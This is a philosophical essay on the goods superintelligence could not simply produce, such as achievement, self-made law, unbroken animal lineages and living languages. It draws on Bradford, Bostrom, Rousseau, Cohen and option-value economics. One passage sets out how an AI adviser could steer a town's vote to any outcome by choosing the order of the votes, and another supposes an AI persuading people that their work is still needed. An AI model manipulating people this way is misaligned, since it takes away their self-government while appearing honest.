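In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Gwen Bradford describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. Requiring competence rules out lucky successes, such as a bad shot that the wind blows onto the bull's-eye. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that the product, even a cure for cancer, cannot account for all of an achievement's value, and that the rest comes from difficulty, because overcoming it exercises the will. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) objects that this singles out one human capacity among many. A violinist who plays a very difficult piece almost without effort also seems to have achieved something. Both accounts require the person to do the thing herself, so neither counts being flown up a mountain as an achievement.

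In 1974, Robert Nozick imagined two machines that help show what superintelligence would and wouldn't take away. The experience machine stimulates a person's brain so that she seems to be climbing Everest or curing cancer while she floats in a tank. The result machine produces in the real world whatever result she would have produced. Superintelligence is much more like the result machine, because its cures would be real. Nozick objected that such machines live our lives for us.

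Patients should want the result machine switched on immediately. A researcher might lose the chance to cure them herself, but that is no reason to leave them ill.

Some achievements are also possible only once. A climber can ignore the helicopter and still climb the mountain. But once an OpenAI model had answered the question that Henry Yuen left open in 2016, nobody else could be the first to answer it. Mathematicians can still look for a better proof or work through the problem unaided, but a superintelligence that solves a problem first takes away the chance to be first from anyone who wanted it.

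### When nobody needs the effort

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if superintelligence went well and no practical purpose required human effort, a condition he calls "post-instrumental". In the shallow version of the problem, people lose their jobs to machines, while in the deep version they don't even need to exercise to stay fit, because tiny machines in their bodies could keep them fit. According to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could do almost anything better than we could, including pursuing our personal enrichment.

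In another review, Chace doubts that the problems would ever run out, because every problem solved so far has revealed several more. He may be right, but AI would be better than people at solving the new problems too, so human effort still wouldn't be necessary.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), John Danaher welcomes the end of paid work because he thinks such work is bad for most people and getting worse. He worries more about automation in the rest of life, because it cuts the connection between what people do and what happens in the world. In response, he favors a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other projects with fairly trivial stakes.

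Superintelligence could make such a life very good. It could give a woman of 90 the knees of a 25-year-old, all the time she wanted and climbs always just within her ability. Chess is a reason to think people would enjoy this, since millions still play it even though a computer beat the world champion in 1997. John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, would expect such a life to lack even less. *Games and the Good Life* explains that he thinks the value of games typically rests on play itself, which doesn't depend on anybody needing the result.

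The designed challenges would not replace everything, however. If pushing a button could feed everyone, people could still farm, but their work wouldn't save anyone from hunger. Hurka thinks achieving something good is worth more than achieving something trivial that is equally hard, which is why he admires Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov. A perfect world would have no room for Mandela's kind of achievement, though Hurka accepts that it might still be better overall. He compares this loss to one described by the philosopher G. E. Moore, who remarked that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, but it would be perverse to keep the pain for the sake of the compassion.

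Suits was less sure that people would put up with it. At the end of *The Grasshopper* (1978), he imagines the inhabitants of a utopia realising that their carpentry and science are only games. Many can't bear this, so they persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than the ones computers make, and eventually ban the computers. An AI could prevent this by convincing people that their work was still necessary, but then they would be living in something close to the experience machine.

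Bostrom's condition also leaves more for people to do than it first appears to. A bride who wants her father to speak at her wedding doesn't want a better speaker in his place. AI could help him with his stammer or nerves, but he would have to give the speech himself for her to get what she wants.

### A good law and a people's own law

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood all the human passions and felt none of them. Yet he insisted that whoever drafted the laws should have no power to enact them, because only the people could do that. A superintelligence might be the drafter he had in mind, but however good its laws were, the people would still have to enact them in order to govern themselves.

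American occupation officials drafted Japan's constitution in about a week in February 1946. The Japanese parliament debated it, changed parts of it and passed it, and nobody has amended it since. Some politicians still want to revise it partly because foreigners wrote it, whatever they think of its contents. Their objection makes sense only if it matters who wrote a law as well as what it says. But generations of voters have had the chance to change the constitution and left it alone, which has made it more their own than it was in 1947. A law that an AI drafted could become a people's own in the same way, provided they were really able to reject it.

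AI advice can support self-government or replace it, depending on what is left for people to decide. If a town's reservoir were drying up, an AI could forecast the rainfall, estimate what each plan would cost and answer every resident's questions. The residents would then understand their choice better than towns do today. But if they got used to approving the AI's proposals without reading them, the AI would be governing the town even though residents still voted.

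The AI could also control the outcome while the residents read everything and voted freely. Suppose the town has three groups of equal size, which rank the plans as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers | Dam | Pipeline | Rationing |
| Shopkeepers | Pipeline | Rationing | Dam |
| Retired people | Rationing | Dam | Pipeline |

Two groups out of three prefer the dam to the pipeline, two prefer the pipeline to rationing, and two prefer rationing to the dam. If the town votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. For example, if the first vote is between the pipeline and rationing, the pipeline wins and then loses to the dam. An adviser who chooses the order of the votes can therefore get any plan it likes without lying. An honest adviser would warn the residents and let them choose the voting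 rule before they knew which plan the rule favoured.

Defenders of AI advice can fairly reply that today's democracies fall well short of this ideal. Civil servants write most laws, and legislators often vote on bills they haven't read. An AI that explained each bill to every voter could make people more self-governing than they are now. But voters might be tempted to approve the AI's recommendation in a second rather than spend an evening reading its explanation.

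John Stuart Mill argued in 1861 that people who grew up under a despot of superhuman ability who managed everything well would have weaker minds, because they would have nothing to decide. They would also find it hard to notice when the despot began to go wrong. A town with an excellent AI might therefore keep some decisions for itself, as airline pilots still make most landings by hand even where the autopilot could do it. People who live under a dictator today have little reason to wait for superintelligence, because they lack power rather than well-drafted laws.

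### Things that nobody can make again

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias in favour of keeping existing valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. He thought we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its relation to us, and not only for the amount of value in it. He also thought we should accept some things as given, without trying to improve them. In Cohen's view, someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make room for a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for beauty. An AI that tried only to maximise the total amount of beauty would make such replacements all the time.

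Cohen's principle seems too broad. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we have no reason to make every sandcastle last for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a better one is available. He also imagines that a newly found second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* turns out to be a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes. Nebel thinks we should exchange it for Aristotle's lost original if we could, but Cohen's principle favours the fake because it exists now. Nebel prefers a narrower conservatism that protects things whose lives can go well or badly. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge actions only by their results can also explain many of Cohen's cases, by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. This seems enough to protect the statue from small improvements,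 because even a better statue carved by a superintelligence would lack the old one's history.

Economists have a separate argument for caution that doesn't require anyone to value the past. It comes from Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, restate it with a simple model. Someone has to decide whether to develop a wild area now or wait. Development is permanent, and the future value of the wilderness is uncertain, but people will learn what it is if they wait. Let *P* be the later benefit of preserving the area and *D* the later benefit of developing it. Waiting then has an extra value, called option value, of

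E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*]),

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. Another name for it is quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

For example, suppose a town could build a dam that would be worth 10 this decade and 10 the next, but would flood a forest worth 8 this decade. Next decade there is a 20 per cent chance that the forest is worth 30, because one of its plants contains a valuable drug, and an 80 per cent chance that it is worth only 4. The forest's expected value next decade is 9.2, which is less than the dam's 10. If the town ignored what it might learn, it would build the dam now and get 20, because waiting a decade to build it would yield only 8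 + 10 = 18. But if researchers will have studied the plants by next decade, the town can keep the forest if the drug exists and build the dam if it doesn't. Waiting is then worth 8 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 22. The option value is 22 − 18 = 4, which is enough to make waiting better than building now.

The prospect of superintelligence strengthens this argument in one way, because a superintelligence could probably find out very quickly what was in the plants. Superintelligence would also increase the supply of ordinary goods but not of ancient forests. Fisher and Krutilla expected technical progress to raise the relative value of wild places for this reason, and an industrial explosion would raise it much further.

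But superintelligence could weaken the argument if it could undo the loss. In the example, building the dam now would be the better choice if superintelligence could restore the flooded forest next decade for less than 10, and the restored forest were as good as the original. Even if restoration cost nothing, the new forest would have to be worth at least 20, or two-thirds as much as the original, to justify building now.

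### Is a copied wolf a wolf?

Colossal Biosciences says it has already brought back one extinct animal, the dire wolf. It presented three pups in April 2025. Antena 3's *Compania de 10 miliarde de dolari care a readus la viață lupul* explains that scientists took cells from modern grey wolves, edited them to resemble the extinct species using DNA from a 13,000-year-old tooth, and had dogs carry the pups. Takahashi (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences announces birth of two more dire wolves*, reports two further births in December. Colossal said in 2025 that it had made 20 edits, although the two species differ at millions of places in their DNA. The pups are better described as grey wolves with a few dire wolf traits. Wolf specialists at the International Union for Conservation of Nature concluded that they were neither dire wolves nor stand-ins for them.

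Reviving the woolly mammoth is taking longer than Colossal Biosciences expected. In March, NPR's *Colossal Biosciences breeds controversy while trying to revive mammoths* (2026) reported that the company expected the first birth in about two years. By August, the company was predicting the 2030s, according to Kluger's *The Woolly Mammoth's Comeback Is Taking Longer Than Expected* (2026). Antena 3 credits AI with letting the team make hundreds of genetic edits at once, with about 90 per cent accuracy, but the elephant's pregnancy would still last 22 months.

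Suppose a superintelligence reproduced the mammoth's DNA exactly. A calf grown from it might graze the tundra as mammoths did and delight anyone who saw it, but it would have no older mammoths to learn from, and more than 4,000 years would separate it from the last of its kind. Fisher and Krutilla compare nature lovers who want the original to art collectors, who lose interest in a superb painting once they suspect a forgery. The comparison is imperfect because a species, unlike a painting, replaces all its members every few decades anyway. An exact copy could give people who care about the genes, or about what the animal does for the tundra, most of what they want, but it couldn't restore the unbroken line of descent that others value.

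Some cases are better than the edited wolf but fall short of an unbroken line. In 2020, scientists cloned a black-footed ferret from cells frozen in 1988. The clone carried genes that the surviving ferrets had lost, so breeding from her could make the living species healthier. Snakes had wiped out the Guam kingfisher in the wild by 1988, but keepers bred it in captivity, and conservationists released nine birds on a snake-free atoll in 2024. Green Matters' *Nobody Told These Seven Species They Were Supposed to Stay Gone* (2026) reports that all nine were alive eighteen months later and had laid the first wild eggs in a generation. The fund behind the next release had $250,000 to give and received requests for almost $5 million. The director of Colossal's own foundation said that the fastest way to end extinction is to prevent it.

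Colossal Biosciences (2026) also argues that its research helps living animals, because its work on reviving the bluebuck, an antelope that hunters wiped out around 1800, will produce tools to help the 29 antelope species now under threat. *US Government Teams Up With De-Extinction Startup* (Phelan, 2026) reports that the company is also working with the US government to preserve the DNA of endangered species. The United States protects 2,300 species, and if any of them died out, a future superintelligence could do far more with frozen cells than with photographs alone. However, the collection will not preserve what animals learn from their parents, and it could do harm if officials came to treat it as a substitute for protecting forests.

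Languages are even harder to preserve in storage. Marie Smith Jones, the last native speaker of Eyak, died in Alaska in 2008. The linguist Michael Krauss had spent decades recording the language and compiling a dictionary, so people can still study it. An AI that learned from his records might speak Eyak fluently, but it would have to guess at any joke or turn of phrase that nobody wrote down, and no native speaker is left to correct it. More importantly, people use a living language with their children and neighbours, and a fluent machine can't do that for them.

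The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts have come closer to getting their language back. It had had no native speakers for more than a century when Jessie Little Doe Baird began reviving it in the 1990s from old letters, deeds and a seventeenth-century Bible. AI could have made the dictionary work much quicker and could now give every family a tutor. Good translation software might also remove one of the main reasons people abandon small languages, that their children need a bigger one to find work. But Baird's daughter became a native speaker because her mother spoke the language to her from birth.

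### Enabling a good without producing it

The best reply on behalf of superintelligence is that it could be the best way of getting these goods without producing them itself. It could cure the climber's paralysis, expose an unfair voting order, catch poachers and teach Eyak to anyone who asked. This refutes the claim that AI would be useless for constitutive goods. For a climber whose injury no doctor can treat, waiting for superintelligence might well be the only way to reach the summit on her own feet. But the reply doesn't support the idea that people should stop what they are doing and wait.

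| Good | Could AI produce it for people? | Could AI help? | What might waiting lose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a mountain | No | Yes | The years in which a climber is fit enough |
| Being first to prove a theorem | No | Yes | The whole chance, if AI proves it first |
| A law that a people has made | No, only a draft | Yes | Years under other people's decisions |
| An unbroken line of animals | No, at best a copy | Yes | The species |
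| A living language | No, only a fluent machine | Yes | The last native speakers |

All five examples show that AI could not produce the good by itself, but none rules out that it could help. They differ most in how much would be lost by waiting. A healthy young climber could wait ten years and lose very little, but a language whose last speakers are in their eighties could be gone by then.

When something valuable could be lost while we wait, protecting it now also makes superintelligence more useful later. Suppose that 100 species each have a 5 per cent chance of dying out every year, and that in 20 years a superintelligence will be able to keep all the survivors safe. About 36 species will survive until then. If rangers and breeding programmes cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent in the meantime, about 82 will.
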